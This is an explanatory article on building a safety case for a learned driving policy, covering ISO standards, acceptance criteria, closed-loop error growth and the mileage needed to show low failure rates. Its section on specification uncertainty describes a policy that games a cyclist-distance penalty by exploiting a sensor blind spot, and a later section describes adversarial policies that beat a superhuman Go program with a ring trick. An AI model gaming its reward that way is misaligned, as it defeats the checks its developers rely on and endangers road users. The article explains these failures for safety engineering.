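# Showing that a neural-network policy's unsafe actions are acceptably rare

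## What does "absence of unreasonable risk" mean for a learned policy?

A learned policy, or neural controller, is a neural network that chooses what a machine does next. It takes in sensor readings and returns an action, such as a steering angle or a change of speed. The rules that connect readings to actions come from training rather than from engineers. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs score well. Developers build such networks into driverless cars, delivery robots and drones. Before one of these machines may operate among people, someone has to argue that it is safe enough.

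The car industry's standard wording for "safe enough" is "the absence of unreasonable risk". *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), written for the American robotaxi company Waymo, traces the phrase to decades of work on system safety and to the recognition that no activity is free of risk. It notes that in the United States the phrase also expresses a legal condition for putting vehicles on public roads. The phrase allows for some remaining risk but does not specify how much, or what a limit for a whole vehicle implies for a network that makes tens of thousands of choices an hour.

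### How the policy acts and learns

A small driverless delivery car, for example, drives on city streets using a policy that chooses an action ten times a second. The state is the whole situation at one instant, including the car's position and speed, a wet patch on the road, and a cyclist behind a parked van. The policy receives only an observation, which is whatever the cameras and other sensors pick up, and the cyclist may be missing from it. The action is a steering angle and a command to accelerate or brake. The policy is a function $a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\theta$ is the network's weights.

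Developers train such a function in two main ways, and often use one after the other. In imitation learning, they record human drivers and adjust $\theta$ until the policy's action is close, on average, to what the human did in each recorded situation. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, usually in a simulator, and the developers' formula assigns each step a number called the reward, such as 1 for every metre of progress and −1,000 for a collision. Training then increases the policy's expected total reward over a trip.

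Neither method sets a limit on how often the car may hurt someone. A terrible action in response to one observation in a million barely changes the average error that imitation learning minimises. With the rewards just given, a policy scores higher if it drives 1,001 more metres and has one more collision. The developers can make the penalty larger, but that only changes how many extra metres outweigh a collision.

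The policy also works in a closed loop, so each action affects its next input. Suppose the delivery car steers slightly too far to the right. The next image shows the kerb closer than in almost any recording of human driving, because the human drivers kept to the middle of the lane. The policy has had little training on such images, so its next error may be larger. Errors don't build on each other this way in a program that labels photographs, because mislabelling one picture doesn't change the next.

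An action is unsafe if, in the state where the car takes it, it leads to harm or leaves the car no way to avoid harm. If a car pulls out too fast for later braking to prevent a collision, the action is unsafe when the car pulls out, even if the collision comes two seconds later. The same command would be harmless on an empty road.

### Harm with nothing broken

Most of this vocabulary comes from two standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), usually called ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when the function itself is not good enough. ISO now lists ISO 21448 for revision.

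ISO 26262, as reproduced in the glossary *ISO 26262 용어*, defines harm as physical injury or damage to the health of persons. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by *malfunctioning* behaviour. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) replaces *malfunctioning* with *hazardous*, so under that standard a vehicle can present a hazard even when every part of it works as designed.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safety measures are in place. Unreasonable risk is risk that people judge unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". All three definitions apply within an operating domain, which is the set of specified conditions under which the system is to function. ISO calls this the operational design domain. For the delivery car, these conditions might be forty named streets, daylight, no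 snow, and a top speed of 40 km/h.

The change from "malfunctioning" to "hazardous" matters a great deal for a neural network. Suppose the delivery car fails to brake for a pedestrian in a reflective rain cape, even though the camera meets its specification, the processor computes the network's output correctly, and the code has no bug. An engineer working only from ISO 26262 would find no fault to repair because, as ISO explains, that series assumes the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it.

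In ISO 21448's terms, the cape under those lights is a triggering condition. It activates a functional insufficiency, here the network's poor accuracy on such images, which leads to hazardous behaviour when the car does not brake. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. The standard also covers insufficiencies of specification, such as having no specified response to an uncommon road sign. With a learned policy, the two kinds of insufficiency are hard to separate because much of the specification is in the training data. If no recording contains a rain cape, an engineer could fairly call that either a gap in the specification or a limit of performance.

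ISO lists failures to perceive the environment, lack of robustness to changes in sensor input, and unexpected behaviour from decision-making algorithms as typical causes. It adds that these are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning.

### Where the limit comes from

An acceptance criterion is the stated condition under which residual risk counts as reasonable. Older driver-assistance systems did not need an explicit one because, as Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk Management Core*, a human who could overrule the system served as a stand-in for accepted risk. ISO 26262 therefore contains no explicit acceptance criteria, only measures that engineers consider adequate. That stand-in is unavailable without a driver, and Salem and colleagues find neither a concise definition of a reasonable level of risk for automated driving nor agreement on which measures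 would achieve it.

One kind of criterion is an absolute rate. A footnote in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, gives an indicative figure of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. The Commission based it on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The figure has much less force than a legal limit. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, the guide from the Commission's research centre, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) stress that the manufacturer defines the criterion and may choose another metric, such as deaths per kilometre or per trip, if it can justify the choice to the approval authority.

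More often, the standard is a human driver. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers, and leaves a government minister to set out the principles. UN News (2026) reported that the UN rules of June 2026 require both the absence of unreasonable risk and performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver. The Commission's 2022 text goes further and defines unreasonable risk as risk above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operating domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended that act.

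"A manually driven vehicle" and "a careful and competent driver" are different standards, though. Accident statistics include drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a policy can be safer than the average manually driven vehicle and still be much less safe than a careful driver.

A third kind of criterion requires the system to cause less harm overall than human drivers would. This allows new kinds of accident as long as total harm falls. For example, a fleet would pass if it prevented ten deaths that human drivers would have caused but caused four that they would not have. Requiring the system to be better in every situation also has a drawback. Myers and Saigol (2020) argue in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* that requiring a system to match a reference driver in each scenario could force developers to copy how the reference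 driver makes decisions.

Finally, engineers may have to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be out of proportion to the risk it removes. Myers and Saigol note that risk assessments often apply this test to a middle band of risk, which is acceptable only if it passes.

These criteria can give opposite verdicts on the same car. Some invented figures, all in deaths per 10 million hours, show how:

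| Where the delivery car operates | Human-driven vans | The policy | Absolute limit of 1 | No worse than those vans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy city centre | 3 | 2 | fails | passes |
| Quiet suburb | 0.4 | 0.8 | passes | fails |

A policy at 0.2 in the suburb would pass both tests, but it could still fail the practicability test if lowering the top speed on two streets would halve the risk while adding a minute to each delivery.

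Regulators have not settled on what "safe" means, either among themselves or even within one document. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether UN, EU, German and British rules treat safety as absolute, meaning no risk, or relative, meaning sufficiently low risk. None of the texts defines safety or risk, but the UN and EU rules consistently use the relative notion, and UN Regulation No. 157 explicitly allows for unpreventable collisions. The reviewers judged the British act, which requires an "acceptably safe standard", to be the clearest, although Britain had not yet issued the detailed rules needed to implement it.

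The German implementing regulation was the least consistent. One paragraph forbids a driverless vehicle to endanger life and limb, and another requires the authority to revoke a permit if it cannot rule out such hazards. No vehicle could meet these two provisions if they were read literally. A third provision accepts danger up to the general risk typical of local traffic, while an annex asks for evidence that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. A driverless delivery car exactly as dangerous as the local human-driven vans would therefore satisfy the third provision but fail the annex.

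Nolte and colleagues are interpreting the wording, and German courts or authorities may well settle on the milder reading. Their engineering point holds under either reading. A vehicle in open traffic meets situations that its developers did not foresee. The remaining remedy is extreme caution, which eventually prevents the vehicle from providing the mobility it was built for. A usable criterion therefore has to name a tolerable amount of risk.

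### From an hourly limit to a single decision

Suppose the manufacturer of the delivery car adopts the Commission's indicative figure of one death in 10 million hours. At ten decisions a second the policy makes $10 \times 3{,}600 = 36{,}000$ decisions an hour. If every unsafe action killed someone, and nothing else on the car ever did, the permissible share of unsafe decisions would be

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{36{,}000} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-12},$$

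or about 2.8 in a million million.

That is the harshest reading, because most unsafe actions do not kill anyone. Nolte and colleagues break the probability of harm into how often the source of the hazard appears, how long the system operates where harm is possible, and how likely someone is to bring the event under control. Favarò and colleagues likewise say that hazardous behaviour causes harm only if the surroundings expose someone to it and nobody regains control in time. For example, the delivery car may pull out too fast to stop, but the pedestrian jumps back, or it hits her at walking pace and she is only bruised.

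Write $q$ for the chance that an unsafe decision ends in the kind of harm that the criterion counts, $p$ for the share of decisions that are unsafe, $N$ for decisions per hour and $\lambda$ for the hourly limit. The requirement is then

$$N\,p\,q \le \lambda, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \le \frac{\lambda}{N q}.$$

If one unsafe decision in a thousand were fatal, the allowable rate of unsafe decisions would rise a thousandfold, to 2.8 in a billion. Part of any such increase comes only from how unsafe decisions are counted. A two-second lapse spans twenty decisions but causes at most one collision, so counting each decision separately lowers the fatality rate per unsafe decision without making the car safer.

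Other considerations lower the allowance. The limit applies to the whole vehicle, and worn brakes, badly secured cargo and dirty sensors use up some of it. If the manufacturer reserves a tenth of the limit for the policy, the policy's allowance falls tenfold.

The bigger problem is that nobody knows $q$, and it changes. It differs between a car park at 10 km/h and a main road at 40 km/h, so every change to the operating domain alters it. It also depends on the policy through the closed loop, because a policy that follows other vehicles closely gives everyone less time to recover from its mistakes. Other people adapt too, and may start stepping out in front of a car that always yields. Measuring $q$ directly would require many unsafe actions with real people nearby, which no one can ethically stage.

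An average over all decisions also doesn't show which ones are dangerous. On an empty street, nearly any small steering error is harmless. If only one decision in 10,000 falls in a state where a wrong choice can kill, even the strictest reading allows the policy about 2.8 errors per 100 million of those decisions. That rate sounds more attainable, but someone must first identify those decisions.

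Myers and Saigol set limits for types of situation instead of counting decisions, with a separate tolerable rate for each level of severity. For example, the limit for a child running out between parked cars might be one death in 10 million hours. If a typical vehicle meets that situation once an hour, at most one encounter in 10 million may end in a death, but if it meets it once in a thousand hours, one in 10,000 may. Testers can use these numbers, but the numbers depend on an estimate of how often each situation occurs. The limits for separate situations also add up, so whoever sets them must divide a total among them and leave room for situations that nobody listed.

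We also need to know how sure we can be of the rate. ISO describes validation as assurance, based on examination and tests, that the system will meet its acceptance criteria "with a sufficient level of confidence". Two kinds of uncertainty limit that confidence. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment. For example, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb may or may not step out, and more training data will not remove that uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, as with the rain cape, and more data can reduce it.

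The manufacturer sets out its answer in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the delivery car, the top claim would be that residual risk on its forty streets, in daylight and without snow, meets the chosen criterion. The argument for that claim would have to support a value for $p$, which nobody can read from the network's weights.

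## Why do ordinary software safety arguments not fit a neural network?

Makers of safety-critical software have rarely had to estimate a figure like $p$, the share of decisions that are unsafe. They argue that the program is safe because of how they built it. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), the principle behind ISO 26262 is roughly that developing software with enough rigour reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. The standard therefore calls for more rigour where hazards are worse, and is not designed to measure the program's error rate.

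### How the argument runs for ordinary code

Suppose the delivery car's cargo door could swing open in traffic and hit a cyclist. Engineers start from that hazard and write a safety goal, which is that the door stays shut while the car moves. They refine the goal into requirements for the system and then for the software. The software must ignore an "open" command if the wheels turn faster than 3 km/h or if the speed sensor has failed. A programmer then writes:

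```
if wheel_speed > 3 or sensor_failed:
    keep_door_locked()
else:
    obey_door_command()
```

Every line has a reason that someone can look up. A reviewer who compares the code with the requirement will notice if the programmer forgot to handle a failed sensor. Testers try speeds just below, at and just above 3 km/h. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the program's statements, branches or conditions that the tests have exercised. If no test made `sensor_failed` true, either the testers missed a requirement or the programmer added a condition that nobody asked for.

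Engineers draw this process as a V. The stages on the left side run down from hazard to code, each refining the one before it, and the tests on the right side run back up, checking each stage in turn. The safety case records the whole path, so an assessor can trace a line of code back to the hazard it controls. This gives the assessor something to check at every step, though it doesn't prove that the code has no bugs.

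### Where the steps fail for a network

Now put "stop for pedestrians" in place of "keep the door shut". A complete specification would give the right output for every possible input, and Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers that infeasible for all but the most trivial uses of machine learning. He suggests a contract, a set of guarantees that must hold whenever certain assumptions about the surroundings hold:

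$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i)).$$

Here $I$ is the set of possible inputs, $A$ the assumptions, $M(i)$ the system's output and $G$ the guarantees. For the delivery car, $A$ might be that it is daylight and the camera is clean. $G$ is harder to write, because someone has to decide what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden a pedestrian can be while the car must still detect them, and for how many camera frames in a row the car may miss them. Even then, Burton does not expect anyone to prove the formula for all inputs, so engineers have to infer from evidence that it holds.

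In practice, most of the detail in a neural network's specification comes from its training set. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, explain that a training set is a poor substitute for a written specification because it contains only the cases that someone recorded, while one written sentence can cover infinitely many. Training also provides no independent check, because it fits the network to the same examples that define success. Engineers can still write partial requirements. The paper's example is that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which filters out some false detections. Engineers can also specify what the data should contain and trace that to a hazard.

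An engineer can trace the hazard "hits a pedestrian in the rain" to a requirement for 20,000 rainy images, but not to any particular weight. The network's response to a pedestrian depends on a very large number of weights acting together, and the same weights also affect its response to kerbs and traffic lights. Retraining, even on the same data, may produce a network that behaves similarly but has quite different weights, so earlier test results may not apply to it.

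A reviewer also cannot check a neural network by reading it, because a table of weights gives a person no logic to follow. Salay and Czarnecki point out that this loss is greater than it sounds, because every human is an expert on pedestrians and could spot bad logic in a readable pedestrian detector even without a written specification.

Coverage fails differently, because tests can reach full coverage without giving evidence that the network is safe. In a typical network, every image passes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single test image can execute nearly all the code. Researchers have therefore proposed measuring activity inside the network, such as which units respond during testing. But 1,000 units that are each either on or off have up to $2^{1000}$ combinations, and tests that switch each unit on at least once cover very few of them. Burton cautions that such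 measures may not directly capture the properties that cause errors. Tests could activate every unit without ever including the rain cape from the previous section.

How much of the standard survives? Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki went through the 75 software techniques in the first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011. Of the 34 that apply to single software units, about 40% had no meaning for a learned component. One of these is the rule against using a variable name more than once. Other techniques carry over well. For example, testers can still inject faults, by cutting links inside the network. The 2018 report counted 83 methods, weighted them by how strongly the standard recommends them, and worked out what share would remain usable:

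| Condition | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Full specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A driving policy usually has both problems. The percentages count methods and don't measure how much each one contributes to safety, so 26% does not mean that a quarter of the assurance is left. They do show that the safety argument has to rely less on inspection, most of which no longer applies, and more on testing from the outside, most of which still applies if people can say what the right behaviour is.

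The 2017 analysis also recommended that the standard not encourage end-to-end learning, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands, as the delivery car's policy does. Such a network has no separate parts that engineers can develop and check one by one. Any structure that emerges inside it can change arbitrarily when developers retrain it on slightly different data.

### Three places for doubt

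*Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues) divides the difficulty into specification uncertainty, technical uncertainty and assurance uncertainty.

Specification uncertainty is doubt about whether anyone has correctly described safe behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the reward makes up much of that description. Suppose the delivery car's developers want it to leave room for cyclists, so they subtract points whenever its distance sensor reads less than a metre to one. If the sensor has a blind spot near the rear wheel, a policy can pass too close without losing points by keeping the cyclist in the blind spot. Salay and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a car avoids the penalty for driving too close by exploiting weaknesses in its sensors. More training would make the policy better at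 avoiding the penalty without leaving room, and a test scored with the same formula would not reveal the problem.

A harsher penalty could reduce unsafe actions, but Bragg and Habli (2018) note in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* that an over-protective reward can remove the benefit of using the system at all. For example, a car that loses a million points for any contact may learn not to drive.

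Technical uncertainty is doubt about whether the system will behave predictably under all its operating conditions, even when the goal is right. A policy outputs an action in every state, including states unlike any in its training. If roadworks have moved the delivery car's lane onto the pavement, the policy still returns a steering angle ten times a second, and the angle doesn't indicate how reliable it is. Eilers and colleagues note that networks can give falsely high confidence in such cases. Better data can reduce this uncertainty, but it doesn't help with the cyclist in the blind spot.

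Assurance uncertainty is doubt about whether the evidence justifies the confidence that people place in the safety argument. Suppose the car fails at one pedestrian crossing in 1,000 when it rains and at one in 100,000 when it is dry. If 1% of the test crossings are rainy, the testers should expect about 2 failures per 100,000 crossings. If 5% of real crossings are rainy, the true rate is about 6 per 100,000, so the testers would understate it threefold even with correct arithmetic. Burton argues more generally that nobody can fully describe how often each input occurs on real streets, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

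Bragg and Habli raise another problem, for systems that keep learning after release. A conventional safety case predicts how the software will behave, and that prediction can become false if the system changes its own behaviour. Developers can avoid this by freezing the weights before the car goes into service, though the streets will still change.

### Safety over a sequence of actions

So far we have considered one input and one output at a time, but safe driving depends on the sequence of actions. If a bollard stands in the middle of a wide lane, a car can safely steer to either side of it. A policy that switches between left and right every tenth of a second will hit the bollard, even though each steering command looks fine on its own until it is too late to avoid the collision.

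Whether errors are consecutive matters too. Missing a pedestrian in fifteen frames scattered over an hour probably does no harm. But at 40 km/h, a car covers about 11 metres a second, so if it misses her in fifteen consecutive frames, it travels nearly 17 metres without detecting her. The error rate per frame is the same in both cases, so Burton proposes limits on successive errors as well as on averages.

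Errors also build on each other through the closed loop. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get for a policy that copies an expert. Suppose the policy disagrees with the expert at a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps, measured on the states that the *expert* visits. Let a trip have $T$ steps, each costing between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Write $J(\pi)$ for the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ for the expert's. Then

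$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The bound contains $T^2$ because the policy may never recover from a mistake. The chance of a first mistake at any step is at most about $\varepsilon$, and each remaining step may then add 1 to the total cost. Summing $\varepsilon$ times the number of remaining steps over all $T$ steps gives roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$, which is within the bound.

Suppose the delivery car disagrees with its human teacher on one in a million steps in the recordings. A one-minute trip has 600 steps. If each mistake affected only one step, the expected number of extra bad steps would be 0.0006, but the bound allows 0.36. On a ten-minute trip of 6,000 steps, the expected number would be 0.006, but the bound allows 36, or 3.6 seconds of bad driving.

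This quadratic growth is a worst case, and it need not happen. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, confirm that it occurs in some problems and present a method, DAgger, that can avoid it. DAgger runs the learned policy, records what the expert would do in the states the policy reaches, adds those answers to the training data and trains again. If the expert could recover quickly from any mistake, the extra cost then grows only in proportion to $T$. They showed the method working on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where mistakes are harmless. Collecting the same data on a real street means letting a partly trained policy get into dangerous situations.

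Later theory has both weakened and strengthened this result. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the quadratic growth comes partly from how the learner scores its errors. They used the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more the less probability it gave the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the extra cost then grows at most linearly with trip length, for a given number of recorded trips. If the total cost of a trip also has a fixed ceiling, the extra cost need not grow at all. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copy worse. Their main results assume that the policy class contains the expert's own policy. That assumption fails if, for example, a human driver brakes at the sound of a siren but the car has no microphone.

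*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) is less reassuring for vehicles. It deals with actions that vary smoothly, as steering and braking do. The paper proves that for some control problems, including ones that are stable and look harmless, any learner restricted to certain simple kinds of policy suffers errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. At 1% growth per step, for example, a 1 mm deviation reaches 39 cm after 600 steps.

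I would not want to say which of these theorems best describes a real car, and fortunately the safety argument doesn't need to know.

The $p$ in the previous section concerns the states that the policy reaches, so only closed-loop evidence is relevant to it. An error rate measured on recordings of human driving is not such evidence, because the recordings contain the states that humans reach.

### High skill and the worst case

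Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because the policy trains on states that it reached itself, but part can remain, as in the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The trained program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but not by playing Go well. It led KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't defend until it was too late. Human experts learned the same trick and won with it without computer help.

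*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made positions of the dangerous type, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

Such weaknesses should be easier to find and remove in Go than in street driving, because Go has fixed rules, a fully visible board and a perfect simulator. But other road users don't normally search for a policy's mistakes as a trained attacker does, and a weakness that only an attacker can find may add very little to yearly road deaths. The Go results therefore give no estimate of how often a car would fail. They do show that a policy could drive better than humans on average and still fail badly and repeatedly in some situations.

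### The case that learned driving is nothing special

In *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, Hawke, E and colleagues (2021) reject the idea that safety requirements are a special objection to learned driving. They wrote for Wayve, a London company that builds end-to-end driving systems, so they have a commercial stake in the answer, but their argument still deserves serious consideration.

A conventional driverless car splits the job into sensing, a hand-designed description of the scene, prediction, planning and control. Engineers can inspect the interfaces between these parts, but Hawke and colleagues doubt that the description contains everything a decision needs, and they consider the hand-written planner brittle for the same reason. For example, a fixed list of categories may fail to make sense of a pedestrian walking a bicycle. Even fully traceable code can then correctly follow a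 bad description of the street.

Hawke and colleagues argue that safety belongs to the whole vehicle and to the engineering work of checking it. The network is one part of an architecture, and the core tools of safety engineering should apply with "some thoughtful adaptation". Simpler, interpretable components can't drive, but each can guard against a specific kind of harmful failure. A large and changing body of empirical evidence would support the safety argument, as they say already happens in medicine.

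Guards outside the network solve much of this problem. Engineers could give the delivery car a separate radar check that brakes hard when an object is within stopping distance. At 40 km/h, with half a second of delay and braking at 6 m/s², that distance is about 16 metres. The ordinary safety argument fits this check because it has a requirement, a few lines of code, and branches that tests can cover. An assessor could then trace the hazard "drives into a stationary object" to the check without interpreting the network's weights. This also weakens the 2017 recommendation against end-to-end learning, which focused more on separable parts inside the driving software than on parts placed around it.

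But the check covers only the failure that someone thought of. It does not stop the policy from passing too close to cyclists, and it cannot detect a child hidden behind a van. It also relies on a radar that may miss things. For every hazard without its own guard, the argument still depends on the network's behaviour, which has no specification and is determined by weights that no one can read.

The comparison with conventional driverless cars only partly works. Those cars also use networks to recognise pedestrians, so they share the specification problem, and "not uniquely challenged" is fair to that extent. But when a conventional car fails to stop, an engineer can ask whether it failed to detect the pedestrian or detected her and planned badly. Hawke and colleagues list telling such failures apart among the unsolved challenges for learned driving. Their example is a car that runs a red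 light, either because it failed to detect the light or because it treated the light as applying to another lane.

A driving policy keeps changing as developers retrain it, whereas a drug's composition stays the same while evidence about it accumulates. Hawke and colleagues hope to revalidate each new version of the policy quickly as part of the wider system, but they call how to do so an open question.

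## How much testing would show that unsafe actions are rare enough?

The most direct way to estimate how often a policy fails is to run the machine and count its failures. The count reflects the whole system, including the weights, the sensors, the brakes and the behaviour of everyone else on the road. But a low count supports a strong claim only after a great deal of driving.

### What a clean record can show

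Suppose a car causes deaths at a constant rate of $r$ per mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without a death is

$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}.$$

Testers who want to claim a rate below $r$ need enough miles that a car at exactly that rate would probably have killed someone by then. If they accept a chance $a$ of passing such a car, they set $e^{-rn} = a$ and get

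$$n = \frac{-\ln a}{r}.$$

For 95% confidence, $a$ is 0.05 and $-\ln a$ is about 3, so the clean record must be about $3/r$ miles long. The 95% is the chance that the test rejects a car exactly at the limit, so about one such car in twenty would still pass. The chance that a car that passed is actually good also depends on how many of the tested cars are bad.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this calculation to American roads, where there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of human driving in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. For the delivery car of the earlier sections, with a limit of one death in 10 million hours, the same calculation gives 30 million hours without a death, or about 34 years of nonstop driving by a hundred cars.

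If one death occurs during testing, the testers must find the rate $r$ at which one death *or fewer* in $n$ miles would have a 5% probability. Solving $e^{-rn}(1+rn) = 0.05$ gives $rn \approx 4.74$. After 275 million miles with one death, they can therefore claim only a rate below 1.73 per 100 million miles, which is 58% above the human figure of 1.09. To show a rate below the human figure, they need 435 million miles in total with one death, or 578 million with two.

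Testers also have to fix the length of the test in advance. Suppose they plan to stop at 275 million miles if nobody has died, but to continue to 435 million if exactly one person has. A car with the same fatality rate as human drivers then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

A clean record is the cheapest case. Kalra and Paddock also worked out what it would take to measure a rate, or to show an improvement over human drivers:

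| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the car is 20% better and that the testers want an 80% chance of showing it. With 5 billion miles, they would have only a 50% chance. If the car is only 5% better, the distance needed to show a lower death rate rises to 215 billion miles. A better car's failure rate is also harder to measure because there are fewer failures to count.

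*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such billion-mile estimates rest on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This has little effect here because the 275 million figure doesn't use that distribution, and the 5 billion figure corresponds to about 43 deaths, enough for the normal and exact upper limits to nearly agree (about 54 and 55).

### The same problem in aircraft software

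Engineers met this problem long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software whose probability of failure must not exceed $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure must therefore be about 10 billion hours. To see a single failure, testers would on average have to run one copy for over a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. At ten inputs a second, the software may fail on no more than 2.8 of every million billion inputs, a limit a thousand times stricter than the strictest interpretation of the delivery car's requirement.

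Testing still takes too long if the software is repaired as failures appear. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. They fitted a line to the logarithm of the failure probability and extrapolated it to the aircraft requirement. By this estimate, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but the last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running. Estimates for five other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

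Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also concluded that the dependability required of the most critical software is often higher than anyone can demonstrate, even where engineers may have achieved it.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* objects to treating software failures as random events, because a frozen program does the same thing every time it gets the same input. The same is true of a frozen network. Butler and Finelli had already answered that the program is either right or wrong on each input, but which inputs arrive, and when, is a matter of chance that depends on its surroundings. On this view, any measured failure rate depends on where and how the testers drove.

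### What the arithmetic assumes

The $3/r$ rule holds only if future miles resemble the test miles. In the previous section's example, rain made up 1% of the tests but 5% of real driving. In the worst case, every failure happens in rain, so failures are five times as frequent in real driving as in testing, and the clean record gives a bound of $15/n$ for real driving rather than $3/n$. In general, testers should multiply the bound by the largest ratio, over all conditions, between a condition's share of real use and its share of testing. The test never included snow, so the ratio for snow is infinite and the record gives no bound.

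In most road tests, a trained safety driver sits ready to take over, so the record measures how rarely the car and driver together hurt someone, rather than the car alone. Engineers can reconstruct what the car would have done without the takeover, but then the injury count depends on the reconstruction.

Independence matters because failures can come in bunches. If they arrive ten at a time, the bunches are a tenth as frequent as single failures would be at the same average rate. A car whose failure rate is exactly the limit $r$ then has a 74% chance of a clean record over $3/r$ miles, instead of 5%. A fleet with identical weights could fail in bunches, since a new style of roadworks sign could confuse every car in a city on the same morning. Deaths in one crash are not independent either. The blog Driverless Future criticises Kalra and Paddock for counting deaths rather than fatal crashes,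 and gets 291 million miles when it counts crashes.

The policy also has to stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires testing on the same software version that the reliability claim covers, with some road testing of each new version. But developers of safety-critical software normally have to find and remove the cause of any failure that occurs during the test, as Littlewood and Wright describe in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997). For a neural network, this usually means retraining, which produces a new policy with no test miles.

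So $3/r$ is a best case. It is still worth calculating, as a participant in the 2025 mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argued, because a claim that fails even if all the assumptions hold is clearly too optimistic.

### Counting what engineers already believe

The calculation so far assumes no knowledge of the car before the first mile. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider that unrealistic, since a manufacturer must have good reasons to expect a car to be safe before letting it onto public roads. With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can express those reasons as a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate before the test, and then update it with the test results.

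The weakness of this approach is the prior. An engineer may be able to defend "I am 90% sure that the rate is below this figure", but not a complete probability curve over all possible rates. If a statistician fills in the rest with a convenient curve, that choice can determine the result, because a test with no failures provides little information to correct it. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by having the assessor state only what they can defend, and then using whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in the car.

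Suppose the engineers have confidence $c$ that the rate meets a goal $g$, which is stricter than the limit $r$ that they need to demonstrate. For a record without deaths, Zhao and colleagues proved that the worst prior puts all of $c$ exactly at $g$ and all the remaining doubt at $r$, just bad enough to fail. Any other arrangement would make the clean record count for more. After $n$ clean miles, confidence that the rate is below $r$ is therefore at least

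$$\frac{c\,e^{-gn}}{c\,e^{-gn} + (1-c)\,e^{-rn}}.$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln\!\big(19\,(1-c)/c\big)}{r-g}.$$

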